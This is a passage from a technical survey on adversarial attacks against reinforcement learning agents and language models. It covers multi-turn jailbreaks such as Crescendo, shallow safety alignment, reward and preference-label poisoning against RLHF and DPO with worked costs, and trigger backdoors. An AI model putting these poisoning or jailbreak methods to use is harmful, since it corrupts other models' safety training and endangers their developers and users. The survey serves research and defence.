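The gradient-sign attack on Atari agents altered every frame. In Pong much of that effort is wasted, because it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how many frames an attacker could leave alone. For each frame, their attacker computed the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

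$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s)$$

Lin and colleagues' attacker altered a frame only when the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities passed a threshold, and then pushed the agent toward its least preferred action. If the agent gives three moves probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the gap is 0.87, and a wrong move will probably reduce its reward. If the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the gap is only 0.03 and any move will do. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking all of them. Lin and colleagues didn't compare this with attacking a random quarter of the steps, so the choice of steps may explain only part of the result, since attacking every step may be more than enough.

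They also built an attacker that plans a sequence of actions leading to a chosen target state, using a network that predicts future frames. It altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first of those actions, observed the result, and planned again. In three of the five games, the attacker brought the agent to the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the future is harder to predict.

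### The first few tokens of a response

At the token scale, each token of a response is a step, and some steps matter much more than others. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the same model with and without safety training, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each position in the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions. For both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

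Starting a response with a few words of refusal is usually enough to make a model refuse. Qi and colleagues tested this on models without safety training. When they made Llama 2 begin with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned from ordinary text that a response which begins as a refusal usually continues as one.

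Qi and colleagues give two reasons why training stops there. In supervised fine-tuning, people don't write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then breaks off. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets no penalty for what would have followed. A reinforcement learning agent likewise learns little about states it rarely visits. Reward-driven training may therefore cause this failure itself, although supervised training alone can produce the same pattern.

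The KL-penalized objective points the same way. Suppose the opening $o$ settles whether a response is a refusal, and the reward depends only on that. In the exact solution given earlier, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the same for every continuation of a given opening, so it cancels:

$$\pi^{*}(\text{rest}\mid x,o)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rest}\mid x,o)$$

Under these assumptions, even perfect optimization leaves everything after the opening unchanged. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying the gradients. In ordinary safety data, a response that begins as a refusal remains a refusal, and training on such data mainly changes the early tokens.

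So the first tokens resemble the moments in Pong when the ball is near the paddle. But the rules of Pong make those moments critical whatever the training, while a language model's early tokens are critical because of its safety training, and other training can extend that effect to later tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version further, using 256 examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Given the beginning of a harmful response, the original model went on to produce harmful content 42% to 57% of the time, depending on the length of the beginning, and the retrained model did so 3% to 5% of the time. The success rate of GCG, the suffix search, fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. The shallowness of safety training therefore seems to explain much of the suffixes' success, but not all of it.

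Those models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow. It proposes having the model assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduced training examples in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. A model's internal state may also contain information about harm that its output doesn't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens a model's turn and inserted it partway through a response. The internal state at that marker separated harmful from harmless responses more clearly the further the response had gone.

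### Writing the attack as a decision process

In a conversation, the attacker can plan as Lin and colleagues' second attacker did. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the attacker's next message. The model's reply determines the next state, and the attacker gets the reward if the model eventually produces the harmful output. The attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP as long as the model's policy stays fixed, as it was for attacks on fixed agents.

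The best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves toward the harmful one in small steps, building on the model's own replies. Many safety mechanisms work best when a single message states the harmful aim openly (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *MT-JailBench*), but a gradual attack may never include such a message.

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) models the same conversation from the defender's side, with the language model's replies as the actions. In its example, completing a task safely earns a reward of 1 and complying with a harmful request earns −1. The defender doesn't know whether the user is honest or hostile and has to infer this from the messages.

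A hostile conversation is one long sequence of tokens, but an attacker may not be able to compress it into a single prompt, because the model wrote much of it and a chat window normally doesn't let the user write the model's turns. Qi and colleagues found that within a single response, a model tends to carry on as it has begun. If the same is true across turns, a model's earlier cooperation could make it more likely to cooperate later.

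### How fast a guarantee decays

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applies the state-adversarial MDP to dialogue. The state is a list of numbers that summarizes the conversation. At each turn, the attacker may replace the user's message with any text within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The model doesn't fit dialogue perfectly, because an altered message becomes part of the true state.

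They want a lower limit on $\rho_k$, the probability that a conversation stays safe for $k$ turns against the worst permitted attacker. If every turn is safe with probability at least $p$, whatever came before it, then

$$\rho_k\ge p^k$$

With $p=0.95$, the guarantee is only 60% over 10 turns and 8% over 50. It stays above 90% for only two turns.

These figures would be the same for separate conversations, so they don't prove that long conversations are dangerous. An attacker who sends one message in each of ten new chats, with a 5% chance of success each time, also has only a 60% chance of failing every time. Liu and colleagues prove that no better bound holds in general, using a conversation whose turns are independent of each other and of anything the attacker does. The decay therefore comes from the number of chances. A sequence of turns adds further risk only if the earlier turns make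 the later ones less safe.

To improve the bound, Liu and colleagues assume more about how conversations behave. One improvement groups similar conversation states into clusters called modes. Suppose a turn that stays within a mode is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, a turn that moves to another mode is safe with probability at least $\gamma$, and at most $\tau$ turns move. If the modes don't overlap,

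$$\rho_k\ge(1-\delta)^{k-\tau}\,\gamma^{\tau}$$

In the paper's example, 17 of 20 turns stay within a mode and are 98% safe, while the other 3 change mode and are 70% safe. The bound is then $0.98^{17}\times0.7^{3}$, or about 24%. The paper compares this with the 12% that comes from assuming every turn is 90% safe and multiplying over 20 turns. But if some turns are only 70% safe, this simpler method has to use 70% for every turn, which gives a bound below 0.1%. The whole gain comes from assuming that only three turns change mode, but a real attacker can change the subject as often as they like.

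The other improvement, called safety persistence, uses the distance between the current state and the nearest unsafe one. If, at each turn, the conversation has a probability of at least $\beta$ of staying safe and keeping a fixed fraction of that distance, then $\rho_k\ge\beta^k\ge 1-k(1-\beta)$. With $\beta=0.98$, the simpler bound, $1-k(1-\beta)$, guarantees at least a 90% chance of staying safe for five turns.

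By Liu and colleagues' definition, $\beta$ can't be larger than the worst-case $p$, because staying safe and keeping some distance can't be more likely than staying safe. They present $\beta^k$ as better than $p^k$ whenever $\beta$ is larger than $p$, but that condition is never met. Their estimates for Llama 2 were 0.79 for $\beta$ and 0.78 for $p$, a difference small enough to be sampling error. Persistence gives a handy rule for how long a conversation may run, but by itself it doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

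The guarantees are also weak in practice. For Llama 2, the bound based on modes was 34% over five turns, compared with 29% from simple multiplication, and both were about 1% over twenty turns. The highest figure Liu and colleagues report across six models is 55%, for GPT-4o over five turns with both ideas combined.

The certificate's main limit is that, in the experiments, it covered only attackers who changed at most five characters of a message. Crescendo and similar attacks change what the messages mean, so no guarantee applies to them. When Liu and colleagues tested Crescendo-style attacks, the models stayed safe more often than the bounds required, but a bound of 1% or 2% is easy to exceed.

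Their measurements do give a rough idea of whether later turns are more dangerous than early ones. Under Crescendo-style attacks, 55% of conversations with Llama 2 stayed safe for five turns. If every later group of five turns were equally dangerous, 30% would stay safe for ten turns and 9% for twenty. The actual figures were 38% and 22%. For GPT-4o, 78% stayed safe for five turns, so the same assumption gives 61% for ten, and the actual figure was 62%. The later turns were therefore no more dangerous than the early ones, and for Llama 2 they were less dangerous. This isn't conclusive, because the easier requests succeed early, so the conversations still safe in later turns tend to involve harder ones.

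### Evidence that the sequence matters

Human testers have produced the most striking results. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 through a chat window. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with at most 30 minutes per tester. On three of the defences, the testers succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated single-turn attacks combined. On the fourth, they succeeded 70.4% of the time, although its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful conversations on these requests had more than one turn.

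That last figure describes how the testers chose to work. Nobody limited them to one message, so the figure doesn't show that one message would have failed. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that limit as a future experiment and warn against comparing the human and automated rates too closely. Expert humans routinely outdo automated attacks on language models, as Nasr and colleagues noted, so some of the advantage may come from the people rather than the extra turns.

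*MultiBreak* (2026) makes a closer comparison, testing multi-turn conversations and automatically written single-turn prompts with the same harmful aims. The conversations exposed more weaknesses, but they came from a different generator, which may just have been better.

The number of attempts can also inflate multi-turn results. Zhang, Wei and colleagues reran five published multi-turn attacks with at most ten messages to the victim and no restarts, and counted a success only if three automated judges agreed. On GPT-5, the success rate of one attack fell from 81.1% to 11.3%, and that of another from 71.1% to 7.6%. Crescendo's fell only from 24.1% to 18.3%. Much of the apparent conversational skill came from extra searching or lenient judging.

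The two attacks that did best under these conditions write each message based on the model's last reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. Lin and colleagues' planning attacker also replanned after every step. Reacting to the victim evidently helps, but an attacker can do this without holding one long conversation. OpenAI's GPT-Red, for example, tests drafts on its victim and then submits a single text.

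Defences can also test whether sequence matters. Suppose two replies are both harmless, but one leads to harmful compliance on the next turn 30% of the time and the other 5%. A score for the current turn is the same for both, but a critic, a network trained to estimate future reward, can assign them different values. With a penalty of 1 for harmful compliance and a discount factor of 0.99, the expected penalties are about 0.30 and 0.05.

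Belaire and colleagues trained such critics on simulated conversations. A language model played the users, and the hostile ones escalated gradually. At each turn, the defended model drafts several guesses about what the user wants, and the critic favours the guesses that should lead to the best outcome over the rest of the conversation. A second critic then helps choose the reply. The table shows how often GPT-5.4-mini withstood hostile users on two sets of requests.

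| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Medical requests (%) | General requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 45.9 | 48.3 |
| Medium reasoning | 50.0 | 50.8 |
| No reasoning, with critics of future value | 58.1 | 61.3 |
| No reasoning, with critics of future value and regret | 75.5 | 71.3 |

The version with regret also compares each guess with the worst alternative. It still helped honest users with at least 96% of their requests. Belaire and colleagues conclude that critics that estimate future value outperform single-turn scores, and their defended models also resisted attacks better as conversations grew longer.

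However, the comparison is between whole methods, which differ in more than how far they look ahead. Guessing the user's intent might help even a defence that considers only the current turn. On the medical requests, the future-value critics account for 12 of the 30 points gained, and the rest came with the regret term. A cleaner test would change only the discount factor, training the critics with it set to zero so that they ignored the future.

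Other defences also follow the whole conversation. *TRACE* (2026) describes one that uses a barrier function, a tool from control theory for keeping machines out of dangerous states. The defence learns from examples of multi-turn attacks and blocks any turn it predicts will push the conversation into an unsafe region.

### Evidence that one message may be enough

An experiment that trained both single-message and multi-message attackers points in the other direction. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to get a larger one to misuse its tools, for example by revealing private data. An attack counted as successful only if the larger model carried out the forbidden action, so no judge had to decide what was harmful. On the hardest tasks, an attacker limited to one message reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, and one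 that could send up to three reached 77.4%.

Nellessen and Kachman's attacker learned to write short messages that read like commands, rather than the elaborate persuasion they had expected. The single-message attacker used only about 70 tokens, though it was allowed far more. In this setting, planning over several turns added little, and the victim's weakness was how it responded to a certain style of instruction.

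Three turns is a short conversation, though, and Crescendo often takes more. The experiment also used only one kind of environment and a victim that one message could usually defeat, so extra turns could add little. The same single-message attacker succeeded at most 1% of the time against Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku. Those models would better test whether a longer conversation can succeed where a short command fails.

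So far, the evidence that many-step attacks work is weaker for conversations than for agents. Extra turns clearly give an attacker more attempts and more feedback. They may also plausibly weaken the model's resistance gradually, but no experiment discussed here compares one continuous conversation with a series of fresh ones while keeping the attacker, the number of messages and the judge the same.

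## How false rewards steer an agent, and what changes when the feedback is a comparison

Unlike the attacks described so far, falsifying feedback changes the victim's policy. The main question is how much false feedback this takes. Theory gives a fairly complete answer for agents that learn from numerical rewards, and the simplest case is a bandit problem.

### Lowering the reward of the better arm

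In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers on slot machines. Each arm gives a random reward with a fixed average. Websites use bandit algorithms to decide which news article or advertisement to show. A good algorithm tries every arm occasionally but increasingly chooses the one with the highest average reward so far.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees which arm the algorithm chooses and the resulting reward, and can change that reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose an inferior target arm almost every time, while changing the rewards as little as possible in total.

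In one of their simulations, the better of two arms gives 0.1 more reward on average. In round $t$, the algorithm chooses an arm at random with probability $1/t$ and otherwise chooses the arm with the higher average reward so far. It chose the worse arm in 6 of 10,000 rounds without interference and in 9,994 under attack.

The attacker never touches the target arm's rewards. It lowers the better arm's rewards just enough to keep their average below the target's, so the algorithm chooses the better arm only when it explores. By round $T$ it has explored about

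$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1T\approx \ln T+0.58$$

times. That is about 10 times in 10,000 rounds and 14 times in a million, and about half of these choices land on the better arm. An attacker who knew the true averages could take just over 0.1 off the better arm's reward on each of its six appearances, a total change of about 0.6. Raising the target arm's reward by the same amount would also work, but the attacker would have to do it in almost every round, for a total of about 1,000.

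The total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards therefore grows only with the logarithm of time. Jun and colleagues proved this for the algorithm above and for UCB, which chooses the arm with the highest plausible average. Their proof covers an attacker who doesn't know the averages and so has to estimate them and add a safety margin to each change. In a run of ten million rounds, the attacked UCB algorithm chose the target arm in all but two. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gave the first lower bound on the total change needed to attack UCB, along with an attack that comes very close to it.

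These proofs assume the attacker can change a reward by any amount. Against UCB, the attacker made a large change near the start, which pushed the better arm's average so low that the algorithm avoided that arm for a long time. Such a change would be impossible on a website that records only whether a user clicked, and Jun and colleagues say bounded rewards need a new analysis.

### Making a chosen policy optimal

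In a Markov decision process, actions also affect later states, so the attacker has to outweigh future rewards as well as immediate ones. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, considered a learner that works from a fixed dataset. It estimates the transitions and the average reward for each action, then calculates the best policy. The attacker edits the recorded rewards so that a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ wins by a margin $\epsilon$ in every state:

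$$Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\ge Q(s,a)+\epsilon\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the target policy. Ma and colleagues proved that the attacker can always achieve this for any target policy by changing only the rewards.

Their smallest example has two states, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. The dataset has one record of each choice in each state, with a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, and moving once and then staying is worth 9. The attacker wants the agent to always move, with moving worth at least 1 more than staying. The attack minimizes the sum of squared changes to the rewards, so it swaps them, giving 1 for moving and 0 for staying. This changes four rewards by 1 each. Lowering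 only the two rewards for staying, from 1 to −1, would also work and would change the rewards by the same total of 4.

If the dataset held a hundred copies of each record, the learner would average them, and the attacker would need a total change of 400. In general, Ma and colleagues bound the total change by

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}\;\le\;\text{total change}\;\le\;\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\,T$$

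where $T$ is the number of records, $n_{\min}$ is the number for the rarest combination of state and action, and $\Delta$ is the target policy's largest shortfall plus the margin. If every combination becomes more common in proportion, the cost grows in proportion to the dataset.

But the attacker doesn't have to edit more records as the dataset grows. Because the learner averages rewards, changing one record's reward by 200 has the same effect as changing the rewards in a hundred copies by 2 each. In this example, two edited records would be enough for a dataset of any size, unless the learner caps rewards or discards outliers.

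Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, extended the theory to agents that learn while they act. They measure a policy by its average reward per step. The attacker lowers the reward for each non-target action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\rho_{s,a}-\rho^{\dagger}+\epsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right)$$

where $\rho^{\dagger}$ is the target policy's average reward, $\rho_{s,a}$ is the average reward of a policy that differs from it only by taking $a$ in $s$, and $\mu_{s,a}$ is the share of time that the altered policy spends in $s$. If the altered policy earns 0.1 more per step and spends a fifth of its time in that state, the reward has to fall by 0.5 plus five times the margin. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to check policies that differ from the target in one state. With 100 states and two actions,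 that means 100 policies instead of about $10^{30}$.

The attacker doesn't need to know the agent's learning algorithm. The proof only requires that the agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such an agent takes non-target actions in a shrinking share of steps, so the average amount of tampering per step falls to zero. The bound on this tampering is lower when the agent's regret is lower, so an agent that learns well can be misled with little tampering.

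This separates the two attacks that required equally large reward changes in the two-state example. Once the agent has learned to move, an attacker who swapped the rewards has to keep adding 1 at every step. An attacker who only lowered the reward for staying has to intervene only if the agent tries staying again. Simulations by Rakhsha and colleagues confirmed the difference. When attacks altered the target actions' rewards, the total change grew in proportion to time.

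### What one false comparison can do

An attacker has much less freedom when falsifying a comparison than when falsifying a reward. Nika and colleagues calculated how many false comparisons the attacker must add to the honest ones to solve the problem set out earlier. In their analysis of RLHF, the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r=\omega\cdot\phi$, and the attacker wants training to produce weights $\omega^{\dagger}$ that lead to the target policy.

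At those weights, the honest comparisons pull the reward model back toward the truth, and the false ones have to balance them. If the weights $\omega^{\dagger}$ give the falsely preferred answer a lead of $x$ points, the comparison pulls toward the target with strength

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{x}}$$

This is never more than about 0.28, which it reaches when $x$ is about 1.28. A smaller lead means that the pair differs little in the features the attacker cares about. With a larger lead, the reward model already agrees with the label, so training on it changes little. The attack that Nika and colleagues construct therefore needs

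$$n=\left\lceil\frac{|\omega^{\dagger}\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\omega^{\dagger})|}{0.28}\right\rceil$$

copies of a single well-chosen pair, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the honest data. The loss is a sum over comparisons, so twice as many similar honest comparisons pull back about twice as hard, and the attacker needs about twice as much poison.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 honest comparisons of answers A and B to one question, and 900 favour A. Suppose also that $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1 and that the reference model gives both answers the same probability. Without any extra regularization, the trained model prefers A nine to one, matching the comparisons. To make it prefer B nine to one, an attacker who can only add comparisons of A with B has to add 8,000, because the 900 honest votes for A remain in the data. An attacker who can design the ideal pair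 needs about 6,300 comparisons.

The theory assumes that the attacker can design such a pair at will. A language model's features come from its internal activations, so the attacker would have to write text that produces particular activations. Adversarial suffixes are difficult to search for, which suggests that writing such text would also be hard. An annotator who only ranks answers cannot do it.

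### The penalty and the distance to the target

The KL penalty affects how large a false reward the attacker needs. The exact solution given earlier determines the lead that B must have over A:

$$r(B)-r(A)=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi^{\dagger}(B)}{\pi^{\dagger}(A)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model gives B odds of 1 to 10,000 and the attacker wants to raise them to 9 to 1. B's reward lead must then be $\beta\ln 90{,}000$, or about $11.4\beta$. With $\beta=0.1$, the reward model learns a large enough lead if 76% of the comparisons favour B. With $\beta=1$, the share must be about 99.999%. Poisoning is therefore much harder when the penalty is strong and the reference model is very unlikely to produce the attacker's target.

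The upper bound that Nika and colleagues prove for RLHF contains the same two quantities. One of its terms grows with

$$\beta^2\bigl(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{\dagger}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\epsilon'\bigr)^2$$

where $\epsilon'$ is a tolerance, and another grows with the number of honest comparisons. An upper bound gives an amount that is enough for the attacker, though a better attack might need less. The bound also rises when some feature is rare in the honest data, but this doesn't mean that rare features are safe. It may only mean that the bound is loose there.

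### When DPO resists more than RLHF

Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO. If $\theta^{\dagger}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and reference policies, the attacker needs roughly

$$n_{\text{DPO}}\ge\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\Bigl(\|\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Bigr)^2-\bar n$$

false comparisons, where $\bar n$ is the number of honest ones. Here $\lambda$ is the weight of an extra regularizer, separate from the KL penalty. They conclude that DPO becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference model.

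The result is useful only when the honest dataset is small. With $\lambda=1$, a distance of 10 and a negligible tolerance, the bound falls below zero once there are about 360 honest comparisons, so it no longer rules out an attack with no false comparisons.

DPO's advantage also depends on the extra regularizer, which penalizes large reward weights $\omega$ in RLHF but penalizes moving the policy's parameters away from the reference in DPO. If both methods use the same features, a policy change of $\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}$ requires reward weights of only $\beta(\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. With no honest data, RLHF then needs at most about $\beta^2$ times as many false comparisons as DPO. This is 1% as many at $\beta=0.1$, and the advantage disappears at $\beta=1$.

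Without the extra regularizer, RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy if their reward and policy classes match, since DPO only rewrites RLHF's objective. The theory therefore doesn't support the prediction that DPO's lack of a reward model lets an attacker succeed with less false feedback. But the theory assumes that training finds the exact optimum. Real RLHF may stop well short of it, as it seems to have done when Rando and Tramèr found the finished policy harder to corrupt than the reward model.

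### Flipping labels that already exist

A dishonest annotator usually cannot add their own answer pairs, but can mark the worse answer in a pair as better. Yang, Xu and Lai analysed this kind of attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) for log-linear DPO, where a response's probability is proportional to $e^{\psi\cdot\theta}$ for fixed features $\psi$.

Their main theorem explains a pattern in the slopes worked out earlier for the reward model. When the better answer leads by two points, a correct label pulls with strength 0.12 and a flipped one pulls the other way with strength 0.88. The two strengths add up to 1 whatever the lead is. Flipping a label therefore changes the gradient by a fixed amount throughout training:

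$$\tilde g_i(\theta)-g_i(\theta)=\beta v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, before the flip. The attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts. To make training settle on the target, the attacker needs a set of flips $F$ whose effects cancel the honest gradient there, which is $g^{\dagger}$:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i=-g^{\dagger}$$

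The theory limits features to a length of 1, so a difference between two of them is at most 2 and each flip contributes at most $2\beta$. It follows that

$$|F|\ge\frac{\|g^{\dagger}\|}{2\beta}$$

We can check this on the question with 900 comparisons for A and 100 for B, again with $\beta=1$, an indifferent reference model and no extra regularizer. A has the feature value 1 and B has −1. At the target, where the model prefers B nine to one, each label for A pulls the model away from the target with strength 1.8, and each label for B pulls toward it with strength 0.2. The honest data therefore pull away with a net strength of $900\times1.8-100\times0.2=1{,}600$. Each flip reduces this by 2, so the attacker needs 800 flips, exactly the lower bound, which leaves 100 labels for A and 900 for B. Flipping takes a tenth as many false labels as adding comparisons of A with B, because each flip also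 removes an honest label.

Now suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 comparisons involve a particular feature, that this feature is independent of all the others, and that 9 of the 10 favour A. The other 990 comparisons don't affect what the model learns about this feature, so the attacker can reverse the model's preference with 8 flips, or 0.8% of the data. If there were a million comparisons and still only 10 with the feature, 8 flips would be 0.0008% of the data.

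In both examples, the attacker flips 80% of the comparisons that affect the preference being reversed. A poisoning rate for the whole dataset means little unless we also know how many honest comparisons contradict the flipped ones. Real features usually overlap, so honest labels on other prompts may offer some protection. Rando and Tramèr's secret trigger word comes close to the case where features are independent.

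The number of flips an attacker needs also depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so the attacker may need more of them. That is true if $g^{\dagger}$ stays fixed, but without the extra regularizer, a smaller $\beta$ weakens the honest labels too. With $\beta=0.1$, the attacker in the larger example needs about 455 flips instead of 800, because a small majority for B among the labels is enough to make the policy prefer B nine to one.

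An attacker who flips labels, unlike one who edits rewards, may be unable to reach the target. If no comparison in the dataset involves the feature that the attacker wants to change, no set of flips will move it. Yang and colleagues show that deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general, so they propose approximate search methods. The theorem's fixed shift holds for log-linear policies and for reward models that are linear in their features, but in other policies the effect of a flip generally changes as the model trains. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) builds a defence on the fixed shift, but the defence's guarantee becomes weaker when some feature is rare in the data.

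### Removing unnecessary flips

Many different sets of labels can produce the same reward model. If an attacker flips 850 of the labels for A and 50 of the labels for B, the result is 100 for A and 900 for B, the same as before, but with 900 flips instead of 800. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) used this observation to develop a general method for carrying out an attack with fewer label flips.

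They start from an existing attack that moves the label probabilities from $\theta_O$ to $\theta_A$, where each entry is the probability that annotators prefer one answer in a given pair. They then look for the smallest change $\zeta$ with the same effect on a reward model with fixed features:

$$\min_{\zeta}\|\zeta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\qquad 0\le\theta_O+\zeta\le1$$

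Each column of $\Phi$ contains the difference in features between the two answers in one comparison. With $N$ comparisons and $n$ features, the equality puts at most $n$ conditions on $N$ labels. If there are many more comparisons than features, the attacker can meet these conditions in many ways and can choose the one that requires the least tampering. Finding it is a convex problem that standard software can solve.

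Kusaka and colleagues also derived lower and upper bounds on the cost. Both depend on the part of the planned change that the features can register, which is

$$\Phi^{+}\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O)$$

where $\Phi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Phi$. The rest of the change has no effect on the reward model, so the attacker can save it if the remaining probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Adding features to a fixed set can only raise the minimum cost of reaching the same reward, or leave it unchanged, because the attacker then has more conditions to meet.

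They applied the method to an attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. The method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It did not reduce the number on a dataset with fewer training comparisons than the models had features.

On the largest dataset, some of the reduction in label flips weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, the method removed 30% of the flips, but the increase in answer length fell from 55% to 27%. The theory lets the attacker set each label probability to any value and assumes that the reward model's features stay fixed. In the experiment, the attacker had to round these probabilities to whole labels, and DPO trained the entire model. The method therefore moderately reduces the number of flips existing attacks use, but its solution is exactly optimal only for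 the idealized problem.

### A fixed dataset or learning while acting

The total amount by which a bandit attacker must falsify rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas an attacker on a fixed set of comparisons may have to falsify a constant share of the relevant ones. The two results also differ in whether the learner collects its own data, so the gap between them may not reflect a difference between agents and language models.

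In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues change only one of these factors. Their agent learns from comparisons while it acts. When the value of a behaviour is uncertain, the agent requests several human comparisons between that behaviour and a fixed baseline, then converts the share of comparisons the behaviour wins into an estimated reward. It stops requesting comparisons once it can estimate the reward well enough.

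The attacker passes on honest comparisons for behaviour that fits the target policy. For everything else, it reports comparisons as if the true reward were zero. As in the bandit strategy, the attacker leaves the target alone and makes the alternatives look worse. The proven limit on the number of falsified comparisons depends on the complexity of the reward and the accuracy the agent needs, but not directly on how long the agent runs.

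In a test of the attack in an 11 by 11 grid world, moving right earned 0.8 on average, the most of any action, and moving down earned 0.2, the least. The attacked agent learned to move down everywhere. The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of behaviours the agent tried, as in the theory for numerical rewards.

The results can be arranged by the kind of feedback and by how the learner gets its data:

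| | Numerical rewards | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | The total change grows with the dataset, but a few very large edits may be enough (Ma and colleagues) | The number of false comparisons grows with the honest ones that bear on the target (Nika and colleagues, for upper bounds) |
| Learning while acting | The total change grows logarithmically or at least more slowly than time (Jun and colleagues; Rakhsha and colleagues) | The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of behaviours tried (Yang, Lyu and colleagues) |

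The growth in the amount of false feedback an attack needs depends more on how the learner gets its data than on the kind of feedback. An agent that learns while acting stops trying actions that look bad, so the attacker no longer has to falsify feedback about them. In a fixed dataset, the honest records remain and continue to counteract the false ones. The kind of feedback matters more for how much effect a single piece of false feedback can have. Neither factor distinguishes agents from language models, because agents can learn from comparisons and language models can learn from numerical scores.

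Results for the two kinds of feedback aren't fully comparable, because theoretical work on numerical rewards mostly measures the total size of the changes, whereas work on comparisons counts false labels. The evidence on attacks against agents that learn from comparisons while acting comes from one algorithm in one small simulation. The attack also requires the baseline behaviour either to fit the target policy or to earn a reward of zero.

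An attack can also require a lot of access even if it changes little of the feedback. The online attackers make few changes, but they can intercept all the feedback. In the grid world, moving right should beat the baseline in about 65% of honest comparisons, and the attacker has to reduce this to 45%. To do so, it must change at least a fifth of the comparisons that involve moving right, which would be impossible for an annotator who supplied only 1% of them.

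A company that trains a language model once on a finished set of comparisons is in the table's first row. It moves toward the second row if it repeatedly collects comparisons of the model's latest answers. Suppose the model writes both answers in each pair, and each answer is either A or B. If the model chooses B 90% of the time, 18% of the pairs compare A with B, but if it chooses B 99% of the time, only about 2% do. An attacker who had already made the model prefer B would then have fewer new comparisons to falsify, as long as training didn't keep reusing the old honest ones.

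## What experiments with poisoned preference data found

In theory, a backdoor needs only a small share of the comparisons to be poisoned, because honest annotators never use the trigger and so never contradict the false ones. Researchers first tested this on game-playing agents, and their results are a standard for judging the experiments on language models.

### Backdoors in game-playing agents

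*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) attacked agents learning to play Atari games. During training, the attacker added a small patch of pixels to a few frames and changed the reward for those frames to 1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it did anything else. The trained agent played normally until the patch appeared. The attack worked with as little as 0.025% of the training data poisoned, or one frame in 4,000.

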